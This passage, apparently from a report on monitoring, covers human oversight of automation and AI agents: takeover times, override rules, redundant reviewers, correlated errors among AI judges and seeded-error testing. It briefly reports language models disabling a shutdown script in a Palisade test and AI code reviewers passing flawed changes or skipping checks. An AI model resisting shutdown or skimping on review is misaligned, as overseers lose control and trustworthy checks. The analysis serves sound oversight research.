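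Automatic intervention is for cases where there is no time for discussion. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived. His instructor saw the dive and shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he couldn't. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. By the early 2020s its developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

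The system's designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. It therefore waits until almost the last moment at which a pilot would still act, and the pilot can override it.

Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash rates of cars that only warn the driver of a collision, cars that also brake automatically, and cars that do neither. Compared with cars that do neither, those with only a warning had 27% fewer crashes into the car in front, and those that also braked had 50% fewer. People who choose to pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, but that would affect both figures, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

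### AI advisers to teams

In the cases so far, the machine monitored one person's control of one vehicle. Researchers have also tested AI advisers that monitor how well a whole team works together.

*Socratic* (2025) tested an AI coach on teams of one person and one robot. In one task the two had to lift heavy boxes together, although each could see only part of the area and they couldn't talk. The coach estimated from their movements which box each was heading for. It then compared the score it expected from those plans with the score it expected if both followed the best shared plan:

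intervene if (expected score with the best shared plan − expected score with the current plans) > cost of interrupting + margin

The designers set the penalty for pausing at one time step and the margin at five in the box task, so the coach paused the task only if it expected its advice to save more than six steps. This is a sensible way to avoid acting like the colleague who objects to everything, because the coach leaves small errors alone.

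Thirty people worked with the coach and 30 without. Coached teams scored 90.8 in the box task, after the researchers subtracted a penalty for interruptions, while uncoached teams scored 78.6. In a second task, a simulated flood, coached teams rescued 6.1 of seven victims and uncoached teams rescued 5.3. The coach interrupted about four times in the first task and twice in the second. People had to click a button to resume, but they could ignore the advice. The designers assumed that people would accept nine recommendations in ten. More participants agreed than disagreed that they had generally followed the advice. Some of the benefit may have come from the coach giving people information they lacked, since neither partner could see the whole area.

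Advice to teams of several people has had less consistent effects. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied 113 three-person teams searching a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human one, and 84 had one of six AI advisers. The AI advisers could follow what each player did and saw, but had no access to information the players had not yet discovered.

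The type of adviser made no significant difference to the score overall. Teams without an adviser managed risk worse, losing more time to members trapped by falling rubble. AI advice clearly helped the teams whose members had scored lowest on tests of both game skills and teamwork, and it may have hurt those whose members had scored highest. That comparison rests on about 50 teams split into six groups, so it is best taken as a reason to check whether a strong team wants the help.

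In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) sorted 2,067 messages that the AI advisers sent during 232 missions, about one every two minutes. With one adviser, teams that received a larger share of messages about sharing information scored higher. With three of the advisers, teams that received a larger share of encouragement had worse or less coordinated results. The most common encouraging message was "Keep going! Do your best teamwork". With another adviser, reminders to use the map markers were associated with less use of them. These are correlations from an exploratory search through many possible pairs of variables. The last one may well arise because an adviser has more cause to remind a team that isn't using its markers.

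*Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) reports one of the few of these experiments that measured compliance directly. In the first phase, 18 teams received guidance from a researcher posing as an AI adviser. Teams followed it more when it gave information ("there is rubble on the right side that hasn't been cleared") than when it gave an order ("go to the library"). People can act on information in more ways than on an order, so it may also be easier to count as followed. In the second phase, which used a real rule-based program and only four teams, people responded more to unprompted guidance than to guidance they had to ask for. This matters because a team that doesn't know it has made a mistake is unlikely to ask for help.

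In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people supervising several drones gave certain kinds of command 6.75 times per scenario on average, and 4.25 of those commands (63%) came directly from an AI agent's advice. These figures don't show what share of the advice people followed, or whether they judged the advice or just accepted it.

Asking people whether they like an adviser is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,095 missions in a bomb-disposal game with AI advisers. Higher-scoring teams rated their own teamwork more highly, but scores explained at most about 1% of the variation in their ratings of the adviser. Most players were young men, and one took part 131 times, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

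### The time budget

A correction helps only if all of its steps fit into the time before the harm:

time to show + notice + understand + decide + act < time to harm

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h and a stationary lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead. Hard braking stops the car in about 48 metres, so braking must begin within the first 152 metres, which the car covers in 5.5 seconds. The times below are illustrative:

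| Step | Driver watching the road | Driver reading a phone |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry or an alert appears | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Notice it | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Understand that the car won't stop | 0.8 s | 3.0 s |
| Decide to brake | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Move the foot and press | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Total | 2.5 s | 5.8 s |

The first driver has three seconds to spare. The second is about a third of a second late, and the car hits the lorry at roughly 44 km/h. A louder alert could save this driver half a second at most, because the driver spends most of the time understanding the problem. An alert that states the problem ("car not braking: lorry ahead") might save more.

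A designer can also delay the harm. Suppose an AI agent shows an email and sends it five seconds later, while the person responsible checks the screen every 40 seconds. That person will usually be too late to stop it. If they need at most 40 seconds to look, 15 to read, five to decide and two to click, holding the email for a little over a minute gives them a chance to stop it every time they recognise a problem. Designers cannot delay a lorry's collision in this way, so automatic intervention, such as braking, makes sense on the road but seldom for email.

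### Touching the controls and regaining awareness

Experiments on automated driving usually measure how long a driver takes to put their hands on the wheel, brake or steer after the car asks them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of a little under three seconds. Drivers were slower when they had been looking at something else or holding a device, and faster when the situation was urgent.

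Those averages can mislead designers, because many of the studies staged emergencies and some drivers are much slower than average. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over driving when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been doing nothing else and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, so a system that allowed only the median time would give half its drivers too little. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions.

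Regaining awareness takes longer than regaining the controls. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic lasting from one to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and estimate their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about seven to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds may therefore know that there is a car in the next lane but not that it is catching up.

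Regaining good control can take even longer. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. In a study by Christian Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds' warning instead of seven reacted sooner but made worse decisions.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in their lane on motorways, generally requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over, before it starts to stop by itself. Ten seconds is enough for most people to find the wheel and see where the other cars are, but probably not enough for all of them to judge speeds or steer well. The car's ability to stop without help therefore matters more than the exact number of seconds it waits.

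### Stopping, redirecting and taking control

Taking control is the hardest way for a person to intervene, because they have to do the machine's job from wherever it left off. Stopping the machine is the easiest, since a factory worker can press a red button without knowing what has gone wrong with the robot. But stopping a machine is safe only if it is safe once stopped, as most robot arms are but an aircraft in flight is not. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave half the records in each place, so its stop control needs to finish or reverse the current step.

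A stop control also has to work whatever the machine does. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models, while solving a series of maths problems, disabled a script that was about to shut them down. A few did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and the models have since been replaced, but the result is still a good reason to put the control where the agent can't edit it, for instance by cutting off the agent's access to the computer.

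Redirecting lies between the two. The person changes the goal or the route, and the machine keeps doing the work. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2018) recommends letting people do this at a high level, so that they can tell a drone to avoid the village without steering it. This suits a person who understands what is wrong but isn't ready to fly. If the machine misreads the new instruction, the person has less time to take over.

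Whoever takes control has to make the change clear. When control passes between pilots, one announces "I have control" and the other answers "you have control". On Air France 447, the flying pilot took control back without saying anything. A car or an agent needs an equivalent exchange, since the most dangerous outcome is that each side believes the other is in charge.

### Who should prevail

*Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for enabling Human-Agent Teaming* argues that people can't be accountable for what a machine does unless they control it, which is one reason to give them the last word. Another is that people may know things the machine's sensors don't report. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor on each plane indicated that it was too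 high. The pilots could see that it wasn't, but they couldn't overcome the software in time.

A collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows that overriding a machine can be dangerous. On 1 July 2002, a controller told a Russian airliner to descend to avoid a cargo aircraft. Seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, and the cargo aircraft's system told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died. The two systems had coordinated their advice, but the controller didn't know what it was. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system over the controller.

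*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) notes that studies have often found that people do worse with AI advice than without it. In theory, they should do at least as well, because they make the final decision and can ignore bad advice. In practice, they accept some bad advice and reject some good advice.

Suppose that a choice has two options, and that a person picks the right one 80% of the time and a machine 90%, with independent errors. They disagree in 26% of cases, made up of 18% where the machine is right and 8% where the person is. Letting the person always prevail because they are responsible for the decision would therefore give the wrong answer in more than two-thirds of disagreements. The person should still prevail, despite being less accurate, if following the machine when it is wrong does more than 2.25 times as much damage as following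 the person when they are wrong.

MCAS and the F-16 system both took the controls from a pilot. The F-16 system acts rarely and at the last moment, in a way that pilots know about and can override, and then returns control. MCAS relied on one sensor and kept acting, and before the first crash Boeing had not told pilots in its manuals that it existed. It seems right for a machine to override a person when the person has no time to judge, when independent evidence supports the machine's reading, and when its action is brief and does little harm if mistaken. Automatic braking mostly meets these conditions. An AI agent overruling its user about a contract or a deleted file almost never meets them, because the agent has time to refuse, explain and ask.

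Whatever the rule, the team needs to know it beforehand. At Überlingen, pilots had a few seconds to choose between the controller's instruction and the collision-avoidance system's, under rules that could be read as allowing either.

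## Putting more than one monitor on the same work

Airliners have two pilots, and in some hospitals two nurses calculate the same drug dose, so that one person can catch what the other misses. Engineers call this redundancy. If each of two monitors catches 80% of wrong actions, and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 80% of the 20% that the first misses, so together they catch 96%. A third such monitor would raise the total to 99.2%.

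This calculation assumes that each monitor works as well in a pair as alone, and that the two don't tend to miss the same things. Let *m* be each monitor's miss rate and φ (phi) the correlation of their misses. Then:

P(both miss) = *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

If φ is 0, the misses are unrelated and only *m*² remains. If φ is 1, the monitors always miss the same actions, the formula reduces to *m*, and the second monitor adds nothing. The numbers below are illustrative:

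| Pair | Each catches | φ | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, unrelated misses | 80% | 0 | 96% |
| Full effort, somewhat related misses | 80% | 0.17 | 93% |
| Each catches a quarter less because the other is there | 60% | 0 | 84% |
| Less effort and related misses | 60% | 0.17 | 80% |

The last pair does no better than one person working alone and takes twice the effort. Redundancy also helps little when each monitor is weak. If two independent reviewers each refused dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's 1,053 testers did, together they would stop only about a quarter of those commands.

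The formula leaves out false alarms, which also become more frequent as monitors are added. If each monitor objects to 5% of correct actions and either can stop the work, the pair could stop nearly 10% of correct actions. The formula also assumes that a monitor who notices an error speaks up, which first officers may do less readily than captains.

### When people share a monitoring task

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered supplies, changed coolant, and checked an automated controller by opening two readings for each of its 144 decisions. Each person in one group believed that they alone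 were responsible for the checks, while those in the other group believed that a partner at the next workstation was making the same checks.

People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those who shared the task each checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, two partners covered 125 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people who each checked 85 decisions at random would cover about 120, so the partners' checks overlapped no more than chance would predict. The pairs therefore lost most of their advantage because each person checked less. The 11% gain in coverage may be real, since a study this small could easily fail to confirm it, but it is a small gain for paying a second salary.

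The controller in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured only how often people checked. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured how many failures people found. People who shared the task and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair outperformed one person. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so people checked more because they expected it, not because it taught them to check better.

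Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding people can make a dangerous facility less safe. In his illustration, each added person lowers each person's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still outperform a single operator, but larger crews eventually do worse than one person.

### Checking one after the other

Many workplaces have people check the same work one after another. In a blind check, the second person doesn't see what the first one found. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey (2022) compared blind and unblinded checks in another simulated chemical plant, where people inspected the quality of products while doing two other tasks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results. Neither person loafed in blind checks, but in unblinded checks, people who followed a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed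 more defects. Those who went first worked as hard as people working alone, perhaps because they knew their partner would see their results.

The second checkers put no more effort into their other task than people working alone did, so the time they saved on checking brought no visible benefit. Pairs still found more defects than single people under both arrangements.

In the 2024 experiments, people's only task was to search 320 noisy images for a rare letter E, which was meant to resemble breast screening. Pairs who worked blind found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. The reported averages imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between the partners' misses, so these pairs did nearly as well as they would have if their misses had been independent. The pairs also raised an average of three false alarms per session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

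When the second person could see the first one's marks, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first person. That was not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. Pairs found about 67% of the targets in the last quarter of the session, so Cymek saw no clear advantage for either arrangement. This comparison is weak because the experimenter had scripted the marks the second person saw, and the score comes from the part of the session in which the marks stopped appearing. It therefore doesn't show how many targets a real pair would find if one person worked from the other's marks.

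The results suggest that loafing is most likely when the second person has other work to do and has seen that the first checker is rarely wrong. A busy developer reviewing code that an automated reviewer has already passed is often in that position.

### Inspecting after a robot

The closest experiment to that situation is Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), *Lean back or lean in?*, in which 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student examined. About half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The marks covered every defect for the first three-quarters of the session, but missed five after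 that.

People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the boards, examined similar areas, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues think that people working after the robot looked at the defects without fully taking them in, much as pilots can look at a wrong autopilot mode without noticing it. If so, a manager who tracked time spent or areas viewed would not have detected the problem.

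The robot moved a camera over trays of boards but did not inspect them; the researchers had prepared its marks beforehand. Participants watched it work briefly and then only heard it from behind a partition. The difference in detection is statistically significant in a one-sided test, which is reasonable for a prediction made in advance, but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided one. The study had no group with a human partner, so the result could reflect ordinary complacency about a reliable machine as much as social loafing. In Brewer Gillham (2023), *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch expects larger losses over long, routine shifts, and Cymek says the next step is to test skilled workers in real workplaces.

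Even with the lapse in attention, the pair would have done well if the robot had been real. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the person found an average of 3.3 of the 5 it missed, which would bring the total to about 94, or 98%. People working alone found about 80%. The lapse matters most if the robot misses the dangerous defects, but it is no reason to work without the robot.

### Whether AI models miss the same errors

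Software teams increasingly use one AI model to review another's work, partly in the hope that different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

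Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* such judges holds about as much information as this many independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation, φ, could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Panels of people were about twice as independent, but the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so an error that most people shared wasn't counted as an error.

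Forecasts show a similar pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the formula for a pair predicts that both will be wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

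A weaker judge can therefore be the better second monitor. In the same study, smaller models that anyone can download were wrong about a third of the time, but the correlation between their errors and those of the leading models was only 0.07. For two monitors with different miss rates, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Two judges with miss rates of 8% and 34% would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But the weaker judge would disagree with a correct answer in about 30% of cases, compared with 3% for a second leading model. Someone would have to settle those disputes, so the weaker judge makes sense only where an error is much worse than a needless check.

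*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models find faults in a piece of work, which is a different task from choosing between two answers. The study planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

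A reviewer that can change the work may also damage it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke five working ones. GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's programs fixed three and broke 13. Claude had written more working programs to begin with, so GPT-5.5 had fewer to fix and more to break. Letting the reviewer comment but not edit would avoid the damage, although someone would then have to act on the comments.

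A monitor can also raise a concern and still approve the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews the model described a specific concern about how the code worked but passed the change anyway, and in 106 it raised no concern. The concern may not have been the actual defect, but a system that records only "pass" or "fail" discards a warning that a person might have followed up.

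Machine reviewers may also skip checks for reasons that resemble a busy person's. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts with the error rate and the cost of checking given in the prompt. At an error rate of 2%, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where a full check and no check had nearly equal expected costs, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. The model mostly followed the costs in the prompt, so this isn't social loafing. But a designer might also lead a second reviewer to skip checks by telling it that the first rarely misses anything.

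### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on why the pair falls short. In the illustrative human pair that catches 80%, restoring each person's hit rate to 80% would raise the total to 93%, while removing the correlation between their errors would raise it only to 84%. For the two leading AI judges, removing the correlation would help more. It would cut their joint errors from 4.8% to 0.6%, while halving each judge's error rate would cut them to 2.3%. It seems sensible to start by restoring effort when the monitors are people and by reducing overlapping errors when they are accurate machines.

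Individual accountability is the remedy for loafing with the most direct evidence, which comes from Cymek's 2018 experiments. A software team could record who reviewed each part of a change and tell each reviewer about faults that surfaced there later. That feedback would be incomplete, because silent defects may never surface. Reviewers who fear blame might also raise too many objections. The experiments don't show whether people would keep up the extra effort over months of routine work.

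Blind checking requires less record-keeping. A developer could write down their own concerns before opening the AI reviewer's report. But they then can't use the report to decide where to look, so the check takes longer. Cymek cites a study of breast screening in which blind second readings detected marginally more cancers but produced slightly more false alarms. For machines, the benefit is less clear. In Song's experiment, a model that reviewed its work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it, did not do significantly better than one that still had the conversation.

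Blind checking can't remove an error that both monitors got from the same source, as when two pilots mishear the same altitude.

Dividing the duties makes each monitor solely responsible for part of the work. If two people each check half of it and catch 80% of the errors in their half, they catch 80% overall. The pair that loafed in the example also caught 80%, but both people had to check everything. Dividing the duties removes the second chance to catch an error and can leave some of the work unchecked, so it works best when the monitors have different strengths.

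People and AI reviewers seem to have different strengths. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave. Formatting accounted for 19% of AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of people's, while missing content accounted for 5.4% of AI reviewers' comments and 24.6% of people's. When both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI reviewer missed in 109 of 139 cases. Some of those concerns may have been matters of taste, and the figure doesn't measure how much the people missed. It still makes sense to let the AI reviewer check references and formatting, and to make a named person responsible for what the file should contain.

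Giving the monitors different information addresses shared errors more directly. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while a check that used independent sources approved 22.9%. These figures don't show how many safe proposals each arrangement rejected, but the gap suggests that adding an independent source can help more than adding another opinion on the same evidence. For the invoicing program, one reviewer could read the code while another, who hasn't seen it, compares the new totals with the approved invoices.

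## Testing whether the monitoring works

A company with two reviewers checking its AI agent's work will want to know how many errors get past them. It may take comfort in a low number of known errors, but that number depends partly on how well the reviewers do their job:

known errors = errors made × share noticed

Nine known errors in a month could mean that the agent made ten and the reviewers noticed 90% of them, or that it made 90 and they noticed 10%. One error went unnoticed in the first case and 81 in the second. If the count drops to four the next month, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. A list of incidents drawn up in July 2026 would have left out the OpenAI agent's access to Medicare files, because nobody had noticed it yet.

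Accident counts are more reliable in aviation because plane crashes don't go unnoticed, but if a crash is how we learn that pilots don't watch the altimeter, the harm has already happened. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) points out that measuring real-world performance doesn't require waiting for harm, and that problems are cheaper to fix before a system goes into use.

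Users' confidence is no better evidence, as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study showed. Users can even misjudge whether a tool saves them time. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the research nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

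Testing a machine alone doesn't show how well it will work with its operators. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it works with its operators. The National Academies committee describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. According to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether the person can.

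### Asking people what is going on

The best-known test of what a monitor knows is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It works like this:

1. Researchers and experts in the job list its goals and what a person has to know to achieve each one.
2. They turn the list into questions with right and wrong answers, covering perception, understanding and projection.
3. A participant does the job in a simulator.
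4. The researchers freeze the simulation without warning and hide the displays.
5. The participant answers a batch of questions from memory.
6. The simulation resumes, and the researchers freeze it again later with another batch.
7. They score the answers against the simulator's record of the situation at each freeze.

A developer running three coding agents might be asked which files the second agent has changed, whether those changes fit its plan, and which agent will need an answer next.

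In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness in a flight simulator*, participants answered 38 questions over six freezes of the simulator, turning away from the displays to write. Their score was the number of correct answers. This total can hide an important gap in a pilot's awareness, since a pilot who gets only the altitude wrong still scores 37 out of 38.

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and they recommend it as current best practice despite concerns about its usability. Researchers using SAGAT pause the task to question participants, which they can do in a simulator but not on a motorway. Participants may also learn from the first set of questions what to watch for before the next set.

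Charles Billings of Ohio State University raised a deeper objection in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference, edited by Garland and Endsley. He argued that situation awareness is an abstraction, which nobody can measure, and that using it to explain an error is circular. If investigators conclude from a pilot's mistake that he had lost awareness, they can't then use the loss of awareness to explain the mistake. SAGAT partly avoids this circularity because it scores what people know separately from what they do. But *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance, so people who know what is happening may still perform badly.

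Billings thought researchers could measure what a person knows about a particular situation, and he distinguished two reasons a person might know too little. Experts may know less than the available information would allow, in which case the remedy is better training or a better presentation of that information. Or even a perfect observer couldn't have known enough, usually because the designer left something out.

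### Other measures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during work, with the displays still visible | Whether the person knows the answer or can find it quickly | What they would have noticed without the question |
| Gaze tracking | Where they looked, how often and for how long | Whether they took in what they saw |
| Rating scales | How aware or overloaded they felt | Anything they didn't know they had missed |
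| Detection rate | The share of errors they flagged | Why they missed the rest |
| Time to correction | Whether the repair came before the harm | Errors that nobody corrected |

A common rating scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, combines people's ratings of their understanding with the attention the job demanded and the attention they had to give:

score = understanding − (demand − supply)

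Self-ratings are easy to collect and can show that a display exhausts people, but they can't reveal a misunderstanding that the person doesn't know about. For example, an Asiana 214 pilot who believed that the autothrottle was maintaining the speed might well have rated his own understanding highly.

The National Academies committee describes a better way to find such misunderstandings, which is to ask people to predict what the AI system will do in various situations. For example, if someone predicts that the autothrottle will "wake up" from HOLD, the tester learns exactly what that person has misunderstood.

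Only detection rate and time to correction directly measure whether monitoring works, and each can mislead if reported alone. For example, a team that corrects only the easy errors, each within ten seconds, will have a short average correction time even though it misses the rest. The tester should therefore report the share of all errors that the team corrected before a deadline. The other measures are mainly useful for explaining a poor result.

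### A seeded-error test

To calculate a detection rate, the tester has to know how many errors there were. In a seeded-error test, the tester inserts known errors into the work and records what happens to each.

For the invoicing agent used as an example earlier, the tester could choose errors from each corner of a grid:

| | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A misspelled heading | A total that is a penny out |
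| Severe | A £40,000 invoice for a £40 order | Refunds missing from some customers' totals |

Past incidents and the agent's known weaknesses are good sources of errors to test with. Without the grid, testers may pick errors that are easy to invent, and these are often easy to find too.

The test also needs correct cases, including some that look odd, such as a large but genuine discount. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* notes that evaluations often don't account for people overriding a machine's correct choice.

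Realistic error rates are harder to arrange. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, a test with 60 errors needs 12,000 actions. Ten reviewers splitting those actions, at 33 seconds each, would need 11 hours apiece. Most testers will have to insert errors more often than they really occur, which probably inflates the detection rate, since people catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. A sensible compromise is to find the weak step with a high error rate, then run a smaller test at a realistic rate to see how much detection falls.

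The test should also check whether the agent notices people's mistakes. People can give the agent a wrong price, an instruction that contradicts the accounts office's rule, or approval for a plainly harmful command. The tester can easily replay recorded human mistakes to the agent, but learns little about how it handles different mistakes by replaying the same one 100 times.

For each miss, the tester records which of the four steps failed. Screen recordings show whether a sign of the error appeared. Gaze data, or a record of which files the person opened, gives some evidence of whether they noticed the sign. The person's comments show whether they recognised the error, and the final state of the work shows whether anybody corrected it. Noticing and recognising are the hardest steps to tell apart, so it helps to go through the recording with the person afterwards, because asking during the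 test would give the error away.

Gaube and colleagues suggest also asking, at the last step, whether the person lacked the authority or skill to intervene, or whether no workable intervention was available. More training might help if the person lacked skill, but not if, for example, the system had no stop button.

Seeded errors can do real damage if they escape the test. The tester should work on a copy of the system, or have someone who isn't taking part keep a list of the errors and remove any that remain before release.

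### Reading the results

Suppose a firm inserts 60 errors among 1,200 actions in each direction. These results are invented:

| Outcome | Agent's errors, monitored by people | People's errors, monitored by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 6 | 0 |
| Shown but not noticed | 18 | 3 |
| Noticed but not recognised | 9 | 24 |
| Recognised but not corrected in time | 3 | 9 |
| Corrected in time | 24 | 24 |
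| Total errors | 60 | 60 |
| Correct actions challenged | 57 of 1,140 | 114 of 1,140 |

Since 40% of each side's errors were corrected in time, a manager's summary might show identical detection rates, but the remedies are different. People noticed only 36 of the 54 errors that the agent's display showed them. If they had noticed all 54 and done as well at the later steps, they would have corrected 36 instead of 24. The agent registered nearly everything but recognised only 33 of 57 errors as wrong. Giving it the accounts office's rules to compare with people's entries would probably help more than giving it another view of the screen.

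The agent also challenged 114 correct actions, so only 22% of its 147 challenges were right. That may explain why people failed to act on nine of its 33 valid warnings.

The firm should also split the results by severity. If half the agent's errors were severe, and people corrected 20 of the minor ones but only four of the severe ones, the overall correction rate would be 40%, but the rate for severe errors would be 13%.

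### How many errors are enough

A small test can rule out terrible monitoring but can't establish that monitoring is very good. If the true miss rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
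|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A monitor that catches all 30 errors in a test could therefore still miss almost one in ten, and if it misses one of the 30, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 15%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take 299 errors without a miss. At a realistic error rate of 0.5%, it would take about 60,000 actions to produce that many errors.

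The errors are seldom fully independent, because one person may catch far more than another. If three people each check ten errors and the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 30 errors provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. The limit is then roughly 24%. For a fixed number of errors, having more people check fewer errors each is better.

Comparing two versions of a system also takes many errors. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%, a tester needs about 80 independent errors per version. The National Academies committee wants tests with users before any software update that affects how users interact with the system. That would be a lot of testing for an AI agent whose model may change every few months. A firm could test whether the agent catches a standard set of errors after every update, and repeat the test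 with people when the agent's behaviour or display changes noticeably.

### When participants expect errors

People who know they are in a test may look harder than usual, which is a serious reason to doubt a good result. It is a weaker reason to doubt a bad one, since people who miss most severe errors while looking for them are unlikely to do better when they aren't looking. But participants may also care less about the test than about their own work, so a test can understate how well they monitor.

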